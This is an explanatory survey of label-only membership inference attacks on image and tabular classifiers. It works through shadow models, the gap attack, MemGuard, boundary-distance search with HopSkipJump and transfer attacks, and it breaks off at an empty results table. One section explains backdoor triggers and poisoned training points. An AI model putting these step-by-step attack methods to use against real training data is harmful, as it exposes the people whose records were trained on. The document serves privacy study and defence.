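# Label-only membership inference and its use in finding memorised or poisoned training points

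## What a predicted label can reveal about a training set

Membership inference is the task of working out whether a particular example was in a machine learning model's training data. The person attempting it has the example and must decide by querying the model and examining its outputs. In the label-only form of the task, the model returns only a predicted class (a hard label) for each query, with no probability attached.

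Membership inference was applied to genetic data before it was applied to machine learning. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that an analyst can tell whether one person's DNA is in a pooled sample, even when that person contributed less than 0.1% of it. Their method compares the person with the pool and with a reference population at hundreds of thousands of genetic markers, and adds up the pool's tiny shifts towards the person's genotype. They concluded that publishing only aggregate figures from a genetic study does not hide who took part. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, asked whether an attacker could similarly tell if a given record was in the training data of a classifier, which is also a kind of summary of many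 individual records.

### Hard labels, overfitting and the decision boundary

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 photographs, each labelled cat, dog or fox. For any new photograph, the model computes a probability for each class, such as 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Some services return all three probabilities, but a label-only service returns only the label "cat", so a user gets the same answer whether the probability of cat is 0.99 or 0.4.

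Suppose also that the model gives the right label to all 1,000 training photographs but to only 80% of new ones. The model has overfitted, meaning that it has fitted details of its training photographs that do not carry over to others. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines overfitting as the expected loss on new examples minus the expected loss on training examples, where loss measures how far a prediction falls from the correct answer. If loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this equals the gap between training and test accuracy, here 20 percentage points. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) treats any gap above 10 points as clear overfitting, so the photograph classifier is an easy target for membership inference.

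Overfitting is sufficient for membership to leak, but Yeom and colleagues also showed that it is not necessary. They built a tampered training procedure that produces models which generalise almost as well as normally trained ones but still reveal exact membership through their ordinary outputs.

Each possible photograph is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the classifier divides that space into a cat region, a dog region and a fox region. The borders between these regions are the decision boundary. From one hard label, the tester learns only which region a photograph falls in. But the tester can also shift the photograph by a few pixels, or add some noise, and query again. If a small change alters the label, the photograph was close to a border. Its boundary distance is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted label, or zero if the model already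 misclassifies the photograph. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) expect that training points tend to lie further from the boundary than other points do. If so, the tester can use many labels from around one photograph in place of the probability that the service withholds.

### The membership game

Researchers measure membership inference with a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and a tester. Carlini, Chien and colleagues define the game as follows in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), building on an earlier version by Yeom and colleagues.

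1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population of examples and trains the target model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On one side, the challenger picks a member, meaning an example from the training set. On the other, the challenger draws a non-member, a fresh example from the same population that is not in the training set.
3. The challenger gives the example and its correct label to the tester and keeps the coin's result secret.
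4. The tester queries the target model. The tester may also draw further examples from the population, for instance to train shadow models, which are imitations of the target whose members the tester knows.
5. The tester guesses "member" or "non-member", and wins if the guess matches the coin.

The label-only game changes only the fourth step, where each query returns a hard label. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still uses essentially this game as the canonical definition, although versions differ in what the tester knows. In the version from *SoK* (2022), a survey of privacy games, the tester also knows the training algorithm and the size of the training set.

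Members and non-members should come from the same population. If every member were a daytime photograph and every non-member a night-time one, a tester could tell them apart without querying the model, and the score would not measure leakage.

### Why membership can be harmful

Revealing that a record was in a training set is harmless for a picture of a cat but can be harmful for a medical record, which is the standard example. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with one type of cancer, to predict how each will respond to a drug. Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out that an outsider who has a patient's measurements cannot read a diagnosis off this model, because it predicts drug response. But if the outsider can establish that the patient's record was in the training set, they learn that the patient had that cancer, because everyone in the set did.

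Shokri and colleagues distinguish the harm of membership inference from what any useful model reveals about people in general. A model might show that a visible trait is linked to a genetic risk, and anyone could then apply that finding to every person with the trait, including people whose data the developer never held. No developer can prevent this without making the model useless. Membership inference concerns the extra exposure that people take on when they let someone train on their records. The EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, lists resistance to membership inference among the things to test when a developer claims that a model is anonymous. EU data protection law applies only to personal data, so whether it covers the model can depend on whether that claim is true.

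Jebreel and colleagues doubt that membership inference is often a real danger. They argue that if the training set covers only part of a population, the targeted person can plausibly say that the matching record belonged to someone else, and if it covers the whole population, membership was never a secret. This objection is strong against an attacker who knows only a person's age and postcode. It is weaker against one who holds the full record, such as a scan that nobody else could share, and the membership game assumes that the tester holds it. Jebreel and colleagues reply that assuming so much prior knowledge is unrealistic. That seems right if the attacker is a stranger, but less obviously right for an insurer or a former clinic employee.

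### How to score a tester

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right over many rounds of the game. With a fair coin, blind guessing has an accuracy of 50%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the tester flags as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the tester flags as members. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are members.

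Most attacks give each example a score and flag everything above a cut-off. A stricter cut-off lowers both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). Plotting TPR against FPR at every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. TPR at low FPR is a single point on the same curve. It is the share of members found when the tester may wrongly flag only, say, 0.1% of non-members.

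These measures can give very different results, as in the case of the photograph classifier. The tester applies the simplest label-only rule, the gap attack, to its 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. This rule flags an example as a member if the model classifies it correctly.

- The model is right on every training photograph, so the tester flags all 1,000 members. TPR is 100%.
- The model is also right on 800 of the 1,000 new photographs, so the tester flags those too. FPR is 80%.
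- The tester is right about 1,000 members and 200 non-members, which is 1,200 out of 2,000. Accuracy is 60%.
- Of the 1,800 flagged photographs, 1,000 are members. Precision is about 56%.

The tester beats chance by a fair margin but cannot identify any single member with confidence. The model labelled all 1,800 flagged photographs correctly, and the tester has no other information to show which of them are more likely to be members. For the same reason, the tester cannot reduce the 80% false-positive rate by choosing a stricter cut-off. The tester can be certain only about the 200 photographs that the model mislabelled, which are all non-members. The AUC does not reveal this problem either, since it is 0.6, the same as the accuracy.

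Access to probabilities does not automatically solve this problem. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and ran an attack that flags examples with low loss. Its accuracy was 60%, as in the example above. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where membership should be most likely, the attack was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it correctly identified every picture as a non-member. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was 0%. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) reports a related failure in one experiment, where so many non-members had a loss of exactly zero that a loss cut-off could not bring the FPR below about 33%.

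Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to show why privacy researchers should care so much about the few confident cases. One identifies 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random about everybody else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any given person. Both have the same accuracy, but the first is a serious breach for the people it identifies and the second is useless. This argument has largely settled how researchers report results. *LeakBoost* (2026), for instance, uses TPR at low FPR as a primary metric and AUC only as a supplement.

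A low FPR is still not quite enough, because real candidates are rarely half members. If a fraction p of the candidates are members, then

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

When one candidate in ten is a member, the precision of the gap attack on the photograph classifier falls from 56% to 12%. The precision of a much better attack, with a true positive rate of 7.3% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, falls from 98.65% to 89%. Jebreel and colleagues applied this correction to 61 published attack-dataset pairings and found that 16 met their standard of at least 95% precision. For some of the others, the original papers reported too few figures to tell.

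### Flipped labels, backdoors and rare examples

A model does not treat all its training points alike, and a point can stand out for quite different reasons.

A label-flipped point is an ordinary input with the wrong label, such as a clear photograph of a dog that the training set lists as a cat. Annotators produce such points by accident. A poisoned point is a training example that an adversary has inserted or altered to change the model's behaviour, and flipping a label is the simplest way to make one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that an adversary may need to control a large share of the data to lower a model's overall accuracy by flipping labels. Making the model mislabel one chosen input can take only several flipped examples.

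A backdoored point carries a trigger, a pattern that the adversary has chosen. For example, the adversary might paste a small yellow square into the corner of some dog photographs and label them as cats. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) explains that the model typically learns a strong link between trigger and label, and later assigns the adversary's class to any input that contains the trigger. The model still classifies dog photographs without the square as dogs, so ordinary testing may not reveal the backdoor. In the clean-label variant, the adversary cannot change labels, so someone checking them would find no mistake. According to NIST, this variant usually needs more poisoned points.

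A rare but correct point might be, for example, a photograph of a hairless cat labelled "cat" in a training set where nearly all the other cats have fur. If a developer deletes it, the retrained model may fail on hairless cats.

The hairless cat and the mislabelled dog are easy to confuse from the model's behaviour, because in both cases the general pattern in the data points to another label and the model has to fit the example as an exception. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found that popular measures of how hard an example is do not tell the two apart. Those measures include whether the predicted label changes when the developer leaves the example out of training, which is the idea behind the memorisation score. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that hard but correctly labelled images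 can also look like mislabelled ones when judged by entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes.

Backdoored points are difficult to find for a different reason. If fifty photographs contain the yellow square, leaving one out of training will probably change little, since the model can learn the same rule from the other forty-nine. A test that looks for isolated exceptions could therefore miss all fifty.

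Maini and colleagues found a way to separate mislabelled examples from rare ones. They trained a model on half of the data until it classified that half perfectly, continued training on the other half alone, and recorded when the model stopped giving each first-half example its original label. Predictions changed first for mislabelled examples and more slowly for rare ones, while examples from subgroups that were merely complex stayed correctly classified. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels flipped, this measure identified the flipped labels with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for measures taken during the first round of training. The method uses only predicted labels, but it requires further training of the model, which an outsider with query access cannot do. Because the researchers flipped labels at random and planted no triggers, the result is more relevant to honest mistakes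 than to deliberate attacks.

### The attacker's question and the defender's

An attacker has a candidate example, such as one patient's record, and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. The attack succeeds if the attacker can do this correctly and confidently for a few people, even if it reveals nothing about everyone else.

A defender, such as the developer or an auditor, already holds the training set and so knows which points are members. The defender wants to find the points that the model treats unusually, such as those it classifies correctly only because it trained on them. The defender can also do things that most attackers cannot, such as retraining the model without a suspect point and comparing the labels. *Why Train More?* (2023) describes an auditor in this position, who knows both the dataset and a particular record, and checks whether the developer has deleted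 that record.

The membership game's usual score is an average over many examples, so the game needs adjusting to measure how exposed a single record is. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) does this by fixing one record and using a coin flip to determine whether it goes into the training set. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) also describes a stricter version that keeps the rest of the dataset fixed, so that only the record's presence and the randomness of training vary. This is close to the defender's comparison of a model trained with a point and a model trained without it.

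The same metrics apply when a defender is looking for poisoned points, but a true positive is now a poisoned point that the test flags, and a false positive is a clean one. Poisoned points are usually scarce, so precision can be low even if the test rarely flags clean points. Suppose 50 of 50,000 training points are poisoned, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. The defender gets 45 poisoned points and about 500 clean ones, and rare but correct examples may be common among those 500. Removing every flagged point can therefore harm the model. When Maini and colleagues removed the examples that a model had been slowest to learn, the retrained classifier got worse, whereas removing those that it forgot soonest could improve it.

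## 2017 to 2019: shadow models, thresholds and the gap attack

The first membership inference attacks on machine learning models used the probabilities, or confidence scores, that a model returns with its label. Shokri and colleagues had in mind the cloud services that Google and Amazon then offered, where a customer uploaded a dataset and got back a model to query. The services did not disclose the type of model, but they returned a probability for each class. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so these probabilities can reveal membership. However, the attacker has no confirmed members or non-members, which makes it difficult to know how confident the target model is on each group.

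### The shadow-model attack

Shokri and colleagues dealt with this by training shadow models, whose members the attacker knows. The attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker gathers records that resemble the target model's training data.
2. The attacker trains several shadow models on different samples of these records, using the same service or training method that produced the target.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records that it did not train on, and marks each set of probabilities "in" or "out".
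4. The attacker uses these marked outputs to train an attack classifier, which takes a set of probabilities and predicts "in" or "out". Shokri and colleagues trained a separate one for each class, because a model's probabilities look different from class to class.
5. The attacker queries the target with the candidate record and passes the resulting probabilities to the attack classifier for the record's true class.

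Gathering data for the shadow models may be the hardest part for an outsider. If attackers have no similar records, they can generate some by querying the target. The attacker starts with a random record, changes some of its features at random, and keeps any change that raises the target's probability for a chosen class. Once that probability is high enough, the attacker can add the record to the shadow models' data. In one experiment, this took an average of 156 queries per record. Shokri and colleagues warn that the method may not work for complex inputs such as high-resolution images.

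The main experiment used shopping histories, each showing which of 600 products a customer had bought. The target model sorted customers into 100 shopping styles after training on 10,000 histories. Half of the candidates were members, so guessing would have a precision of 50%. The attack's median precision across the classes was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's in its default configuration, and it found nearly all the members. When the attacker had only synthetic records made by querying Google's model, overall precision fell only from 93.5% to 89.6%, but the share of members found fell from 99% to 53%.

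The attack also worked on a Google model trained on Texas hospital records to predict a patient's main procedure. The attack's precision was 66% overall, but above 85% for more than 20 of the 100 procedures. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, precision was at least 97%. However, the largest of these models classified only 20% of new photographs correctly, so they were unusually easy to attack. The headline result on purchases may also somewhat overstate how well the attack works. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* repeated the attack on a variant of the purchase data and measured a precision of about 67%.

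### Fewer shadow models, then none

Shokri and colleagues trained between 10 and 100 shadow models for most of their targets. Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Leaks*, showed that one is usually enough. Their attack classifier uses only the three highest probabilities, in descending order, and ignores which class each belongs to. On CIFAR-100, its precision and TPR were both 95%. The original attack, with ten shadow models and 100 attack classifiers, had a precision of 95% and a TPR of 94%.

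Since the sorted probabilities are not tied to particular classes, the attacker can train the shadow model on an unrelated task. Salem and colleagues used a shadow model trained on newsgroup posts to attack a CIFAR-100 image classifier with 94% precision. This works if the patterns of probabilities for members and for non-members are similar across the two tasks, which is not always the case. For example, the attack was ineffective between handwritten digits and a ten-class version of the purchase data.

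Salem and colleagues then removed the shadow model altogether. The attacker predicts "member" if the target's highest class probability for the candidate exceeds a global threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker queries the target with random inputs, such as images of random pixels, which are almost certainly not in the training set. A threshold exceeded by about 10% of the random inputs worked well on most of the datasets. No fixed threshold, such as 50%, worked on all of them, which suggests that confidence has to be judged relative to each model.

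Yeom and colleagues also used a global threshold, but applied it to the loss. For most classifiers, the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to its correct label, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Their attack predicts "member" if the loss is no higher than the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. The attack takes only one query and no training, but unlike Salem and colleagues' threshold, it needs the example's correct label.

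The simpler attack was less precise. Yeom and colleagues measured its precision at 69% on CIFAR-10, against 72% to 74% for the shadow-model attack, and at 87% on CIFAR-100, against more than 99%. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* later found that the loss threshold was the better attack on CIFAR-100 but that the shadow-model attack was more precise on hospital records, so the ranking seems to depend on the data and the set-up.

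Researchers soon adopted thresholds as a convenient substitute for shadow training. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) used a confidence threshold in most of its experiments because its accuracy was close to that of a neural network trained on shadow models. Both methods are still used for comparison. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) includes an attack that uses average loss as a global threshold, and *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses the shadow-model attack to represent an attacker who can see probabilities.

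### The gap attack

Yeom and colleagues also described an attack that can work without the model's output probabilities. It applies to any loss that cannot exceed some maximum B, and it predicts "non-member" with probability equal to the example's loss divided by B. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then B is 1, and the attack labels every misclassified example a non-member and every correctly classified example a member. Choquette-Choo and colleagues later named this the gap attack.

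Its accuracy follows directly from the model's own accuracy. On members, the attack is right whenever the model is right, so its success rate equals the training accuracy. On non-members, the attack is right whenever the model is wrong, so its success rate is 1 minus the test accuracy. If half of the candidates are members, then

attack accuracy = ½ × training accuracy + ½ × (1 − test accuracy) = ½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2.

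For a model with 100% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy, the formula gives ½ + 0.30 / 2 = 0.65, so the attack is right 65% of the time.

All of the gap attack's errors here are non-members that the model classifies correctly, which a single label cannot separate from members. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, point to this as the attack's basic weakness. A loss threshold can sometimes separate these non-members from members, for instance if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for a training photograph and 0.6 for a new one.

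The formula also doesn't show which errors the attack makes. A model with 90% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy has the same 30-point gap, so the attack is again right 65% of the time. But this model misclassifies 10% of its members, so the attack wrongly labels them non-members. A misclassified example is certain to be a non-member only if the model has fitted its training set perfectly. Researchers later measured memorisation of single examples by averaging the same right-or-wrong check over many retrained models.

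The gap attack is a baseline for measuring how much the shadow-model attack gained from probabilities. Shokri and colleagues report training accuracy, test accuracy and attack precision for several Google-trained models. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the gap attack's precision is the training accuracy divided by the sum of the training and test accuracies. The last column below lists this value for each model.

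| Data | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Precision of shadow-model attack | Precision of gap attack (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% | 51.5% |
| Purchases | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% | 53.6% |
| Purchases | 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% | 56.1% |
| Purchases | 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% | 59.1% |
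| Purchases | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% | 60.3% |
| Locations visited | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% | 59.8% |
| Hospital stays | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 56.4% |

In the first four rows, the shadow-model attack is less than three percentage points ahead, so the probabilities were of little use beyond showing whether the model's prediction was correct. They made a large difference on the purchase data with 50 or 100 classes. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model with more classes has to store more about its training data to distinguish between the classes, and that its longer list of probabilities gives an attacker more information.

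The gap between training and test accuracy still helps predict how well much stronger attacks do. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, attacked more than 1,000 image classifiers with a newer method that uses probabilities. One classifier had a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 76.6%, and the attack found 19.6% of its members at an FPR of 0.1%. They trained another with several kinds of data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping and mirroring). Its training and test accuracies were 94.9% and 89.2%, and the attack found only 0.18% of its members.

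By the formula, the gap attack's accuracy would fall only from 62% to 53% between these two models, even though confident identifications dropped a hundredfold. A larger gap also doesn't always mean more leakage. A model that Rahmani and colleagues trained with mirrored images had a slightly larger gap than the model with no augmentation, but the attack found only 4.5% of its members.

### MemGuard and the case for hiding scores

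If probabilities reveal members, an obvious defence is to stop returning them. Shokri and colleagues tested this on models they had trained themselves. On purchase data, their attack was 92% accurate with all the probabilities, 89% with only the highest one and 66% with only the label. On hospital records, the corresponding figures were 83%, 82% and 73%.

They concluded that returning only a label does not fully prevent membership inference, and suggested that the model assigns members and non-members to different wrong classes. On purchases, the gap attack is a simpler explanation. The attack's reported precision and TPR imply that it flagged about 66% of non-members, and the gap attack would flag the same share because the model's test accuracy was also 66%. On hospital records, it flagged about 46% of non-members although the model classified 55% of new records correctly, so the attack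 classifiers had apparently learned something more than the gap attack.

Returning only labels makes a service less useful to customers who want to know how certain a prediction is. In *MemGuard*, Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) proposed to keep returning probabilities but alter them so that they no longer reveal membership. Their defence uses the fact that an attack classifier is itself a machine learning model, so small, carefully chosen changes to its input can fool it.

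1. The defender trains a membership classifier, using known members and non-members of the target model. It converts a set of probabilities into an estimated chance that the example is a member.
2. For each query, the defender searches for the smallest change to the probabilities that brings this estimate to 50%. The altered probabilities must still add up to 1, and the most likely class must stay the same.
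3. The defender returns either the altered or the original probabilities, choosing at random with odds that keep the average change within a set budget.

For example, the model might give a photograph probabilities of 0.97 for cat, 0.02 for dog and 0.01 for fox, and the search might change them to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The three changes add up to 0.74. If the budget is 0.37, the defender returns the altered probabilities with probability 0.5, and the predicted label is "cat" either way.

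Jia and colleagues anticipated some ways around this defence. They aimed for an estimate of 50% rather than reversing the classifier's prediction, because an attacker who knew about the reversal could undo it. They also made the random choice depend on the input, so that an attacker who repeats a query always gets the same answer and cannot work out which version is the original.

On records of places that people had visited, the attacks were 65% to 81% accurate against the undefended model. MemGuard reduced all of them to 50%, the level of random guessing, with an average total change to the confidence scores of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 2. The attacks included one that used a different type of classifier from the defender's, and some by attackers who knew about MemGuard and adapted to it. MemGuard did not change any predicted labels. A competing defence that combined several models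 also reduced an attack to 50% on these records, but it changed 56% of the labels.

It was therefore reasonable to think that developers could protect the training set by distorting or withholding the probabilities. Li and Zhang wrote in 2020 that attacks based on scores "can be trivially mitigated" if a model returns only its label. They worried that developers might claim privacy too early for this reason, since blocking the known attacks does not prove that the model has stopped leaking.

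Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard only against random guessing and attacks that take probabilities as input. MemGuard never changes the predicted label, so it has no effect on the gap attack. Based on the training and test accuracies they report, the gap attack would be right about 70% of the time on the location records, 74% on hospital records and 63.5% on images of tissue samples. On the hospital and tissue data, this is slightly better than any of their attacks achieved even without MemGuard. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, soon broke the defence with simple thresholds, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues did so with labels alone.

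## 2020 to 2021: membership from labels alone

In 2020, Choquette-Choo et al. and Li and Zhang independently found that an attacker can recover much of the membership information in a model's probabilities by testing how hard it is to change an example's predicted label.

### Why robustness can stand in for confidence

A model is robust on an example if small changes to the example leave the predicted label as it was. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes, robustness and confidence carry the same information. The model multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1:

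confidence = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here w is the list of weights and w·x is the weighted sum. The decision boundary lies wherever the total is zero, because the confidence there is exactly 50%. The shortest path to it runs parallel to w, and each unit of distance along that path changes the total by ‖w‖, the norm (or length) of w. This gives

boundary distance = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖ = σ⁻¹(confidence) / ‖w‖,

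where σ⁻¹(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the inverse of σ. If ‖w‖ is 2, for example, an input with a confidence of 0.9 lies 1.1 units from the boundary, and one with a confidence of 0.99 lies 2.3 units from it. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every input, ranking examples by distance puts them in the same order as ranking them by confidence. An attacker who can measure the distance therefore loses nothing when the service withholds the confidence.

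This equation does not hold for a deep network, whose confidence can fall steeply around one photograph and gently around another, so two photographs with the same confidence may lie at different distances from the boundary. Choquette-Choo and colleagues assume the relationship still holds approximately. They cite earlier work suggesting that deep networks behave almost linearly close to the data, and other work suggesting that points outside the training set lie nearer to the boundary.

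Li and Zhang tested the assumption by estimating a certified radius for each example, a distance within which the label provably cannot change. They added random noise to each example many times and counted the labels the model returned. Strictly, the guarantee applies only to a smoothed version of the model that returns the most common label under noise. Members had the larger average radius in 23 of the 24 models they examined, but the difference varied a lot. In one CIFAR-10 model the averages were 0.181 for members and 0.091 for non-members, and in another they were 0.1036 and 0.1032.

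Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, were more sceptical. They gave the attacker full access to the model and the membership status of up to 80% of the examples. They still found that correctly classified members and non-members had much the same confidence, gradients and distance to the decision boundary. The only considerable difference was between correctly and incorrectly classified examples, which the gap attack already uses.

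The two groups studied very different models. Li and Zhang trained their CIFAR-10 models on 3,000 images or fewer, while two of Rezaei and Liu's CIFAR-10 networks classified about 94% and 95% of new images correctly. A clear average difference in boundary distance may therefore be more typical of overfitted models than of deep networks in general.

### Shifted copies and random noise

The cheapest of the new attacks uses data augmentation. Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe it as follows.

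1. The attacker makes altered copies of the candidate image. With rotations, the attacker turns it r degrees in each direction, which gives three images including the original. With shifts, the attacker moves it by a total of d pixels horizontally and vertically, in every possible combination, which gives 4d + 1 images including the original.
2. The attacker queries the target model with each image and records whether the label is right, for example as 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.
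3. A small neural network converts this record into a prediction of "member" or "non-member". The attacker has already trained it on a shadow model's answers for known members and non-members.

On CIFAR-10 models trained on 2,500 images, this attack beat the gap attack when it used rotations of 1 to 8 degrees or shifts of 1 or 2 pixels. The best settings gained 3 to 4 percentage points. Very small changes rarely alter any label, and large ones cause mistakes on members and non-members alike, so neither helps tell the two groups apart.

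A shopping history or a hospital record can't be rotated like an image, so Choquette-Choo and colleagues used random noise instead. The attacker makes many copies of the candidate, adds a little noise to each, and counts how many the model still classifies correctly. If the features are yes-or-no values, such as whether a customer bought a product, the attacker flips each one with a small probability. The attacker chooses the amount of noise by trying different levels on a shadow model.

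In a linear model, this count is another way to measure boundary distance. If the noise has a standard deviation of s in every direction, then

expected share of correct copies = Φ(boundary distance / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s equal to 1, the model would correctly classify about 86% of the copies of an example at a distance of 1.1, and 99% at a distance of 2.3. For a deep network the count is only a rough proxy. *Res-MIA* (2026), which proposes an attack based on changing image resolution, points out that label-only attacks often depend on being able to construct meaningful variations of the input. This is easier for some kinds of data than for others.

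### Measuring boundary distance with HopSkipJump

Both groups measured boundary distance with a search algorithm that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) developed in *HopSkipJumpAttack* to create adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a model give the wrong label. Finding the smallest such change also gives the boundary distance, and the algorithm needs only the model's labels to do this.

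Suppose that the candidate is a photograph of a cat and the model labels it "cat". The search then runs as follows.

1. The attacker blends the photograph with random pixels, increasing the share of random pixels until the model returns some other label. The result is a misclassified starting point, usually far from the photograph.
2. The attacker finds the boundary by bisection. This means querying the point halfway between the photograph and the misclassified point, keeping the half of the line across which the label changes, and repeating until the remaining interval is very short.
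3. From this place on the boundary, the attacker takes many tiny steps in random directions and queries the model after each. A step counts as +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is still "cat". Multiplying each direction by its +1 or −1 and averaging the results gives an estimate of the direction that leads most directly away from the cat region.
4. The attacker moves in that direction. The first step is as long as the current distance from the photograph, and later rounds divide the distance by the square root of the round number. If the new point is back in the cat region, the attacker halves the step until it is not.
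5. The attacker bisects again between the new point and the photograph, which gives a new boundary point, and repeats from step 3.

When the attacker runs out of queries, the distance between the photograph and the last boundary point is the estimate.

Stepping away from the cat region helps the attacker find a boundary point closer to the photograph. Suppose the boundary is a flat surface, the photograph is 1 unit above it, and the first boundary point is 3 units to one side. The photograph and that point are then about 3.16 units apart. The attacker steps 3.16 units straight down from the point and draws a line back up to the photograph. This line crosses the boundary only 0.72 units to the side, so the distance falls to 1.23. A second round reduces it to 1.07, close to the photograph's true distance of 1 from the boundary.

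The third step uses most of the queries. Chen and colleagues begin with 100 random directions and add more in each round, so the estimate is steadier in later rounds. Bisection never lands exactly on the boundary, so one label tends to be more common than the other. To correct for this, they subtract the average of the +1s and −1s before multiplying. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, with pixel values between 0 and 1, their median distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. An earlier label-only search reached 2.78 after 1,000 queries.

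A real boundary is curved, so the search can settle at a point that is closer than those around it but not the closest overall. Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, ran the search ten times on the same images and found that only about half of them came near their smallest distance. The result depended heavily on the class of the starting point. For an image of a cat, a search that starts in the dog region tends to find the border between cat and dog, even if the border between cat and fox is closer. Xu instead starts one search in each of the other classes and drops those whose distance falls slowly. Xu's findings mean that some of the errors in the 2020 attacks came from the search rather than from how the model treats members.

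### The transfer attack

Li and Zhang also proposed an attack in which the attacker builds an imitation of the target model and tests the candidate on the imitation. The attacker never submits the candidate to the target itself.

1. The attacker collects data from the same population as the target's training set.
2. The attacker queries the target with each of these examples and replaces its original label with the one that the target returns.
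3. The attacker trains a shadow model on the relabelled data.
4. The attacker computes the shadow model's loss on the candidate, using the candidate's correct label, and predicts "member" if the loss is below a threshold.

The shadow model provides probabilities, so the attacker can use a score-based attack even though the target returns only labels. In Li and Zhang's plots, members of the target's training set had visibly lower losses on the shadow model than non-members. This is surprising because the shadow model was not trained on the candidate, whether or not the target was. Li and Zhang's explanation is that the target's labels carry traces of its training set, and that a model trained on those labels reproduces some of those traces.

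The transfer attack worked best against a CIFAR-10 model trained on only 100 images, where its AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the gap attack. The attacker had 46,000 images for the shadow model. On CIFAR-100 and a set of face photographs, the transfer attack did little better than the gap attack, which Li and Zhang attribute to having relatively less shadow data. Their own test suggests that the amount of data makes only a small difference, at least on CIFAR-100, where increasing the shadow dataset from 5,000 to 42,000 images raised the AUC only from about 0.78 to 0.81. The size of the shadow network also had little effect.

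### Choosing a threshold

An attacker needs a threshold for how large a candidate's boundary distance must be to indicate membership. Choquette-Choo and colleagues set it with a shadow model, which the attacker trains on similar data with the same architecture as the target. The attacker then measures the distances of the shadow model's members and non-members and picks the global threshold that separates them most accurately. Using more than one shadow model made no significant difference.

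Li and Zhang wanted an attack that works without similar data, so they set the threshold with random inputs, as Salem and colleagues had done for confidence. The attacker runs HopSkipJump on random images to find each one's distance from the boundary, sorts the distances and uses one, such as the median, as the threshold. Li and Zhang describe drawing each pixel from a uniform distribution, but their pseudocode uses a Gaussian one, so it is unclear which they used.

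With 100 random images, any threshold between the 30th and the 80th percentile worked about equally well. However, Li and Zhang tested this only on their most overfitted models, three of which they had trained on 100 images each. Members and non-members of such models are so far apart that many thresholds will separate them. An attacker can use random images to estimate the general scale of distances in the target model, but not where real non-members end and members begin. A shadow model can be used to estimate this if the attacker can find suitable data and knows how the developer trained the target.

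### How well the attacks worked

Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared their attacks with the gap attack and with the shadow-model attack on confidence scores. Half of the candidates were members. The table gives the accuracy of each attack. For their own attacks, it shows the boundary-distance results on the two image datasets and the random-noise results on the rest.

| Data | Gap attack | Label-only attack | Confidence scores |
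|---|---|---|---|
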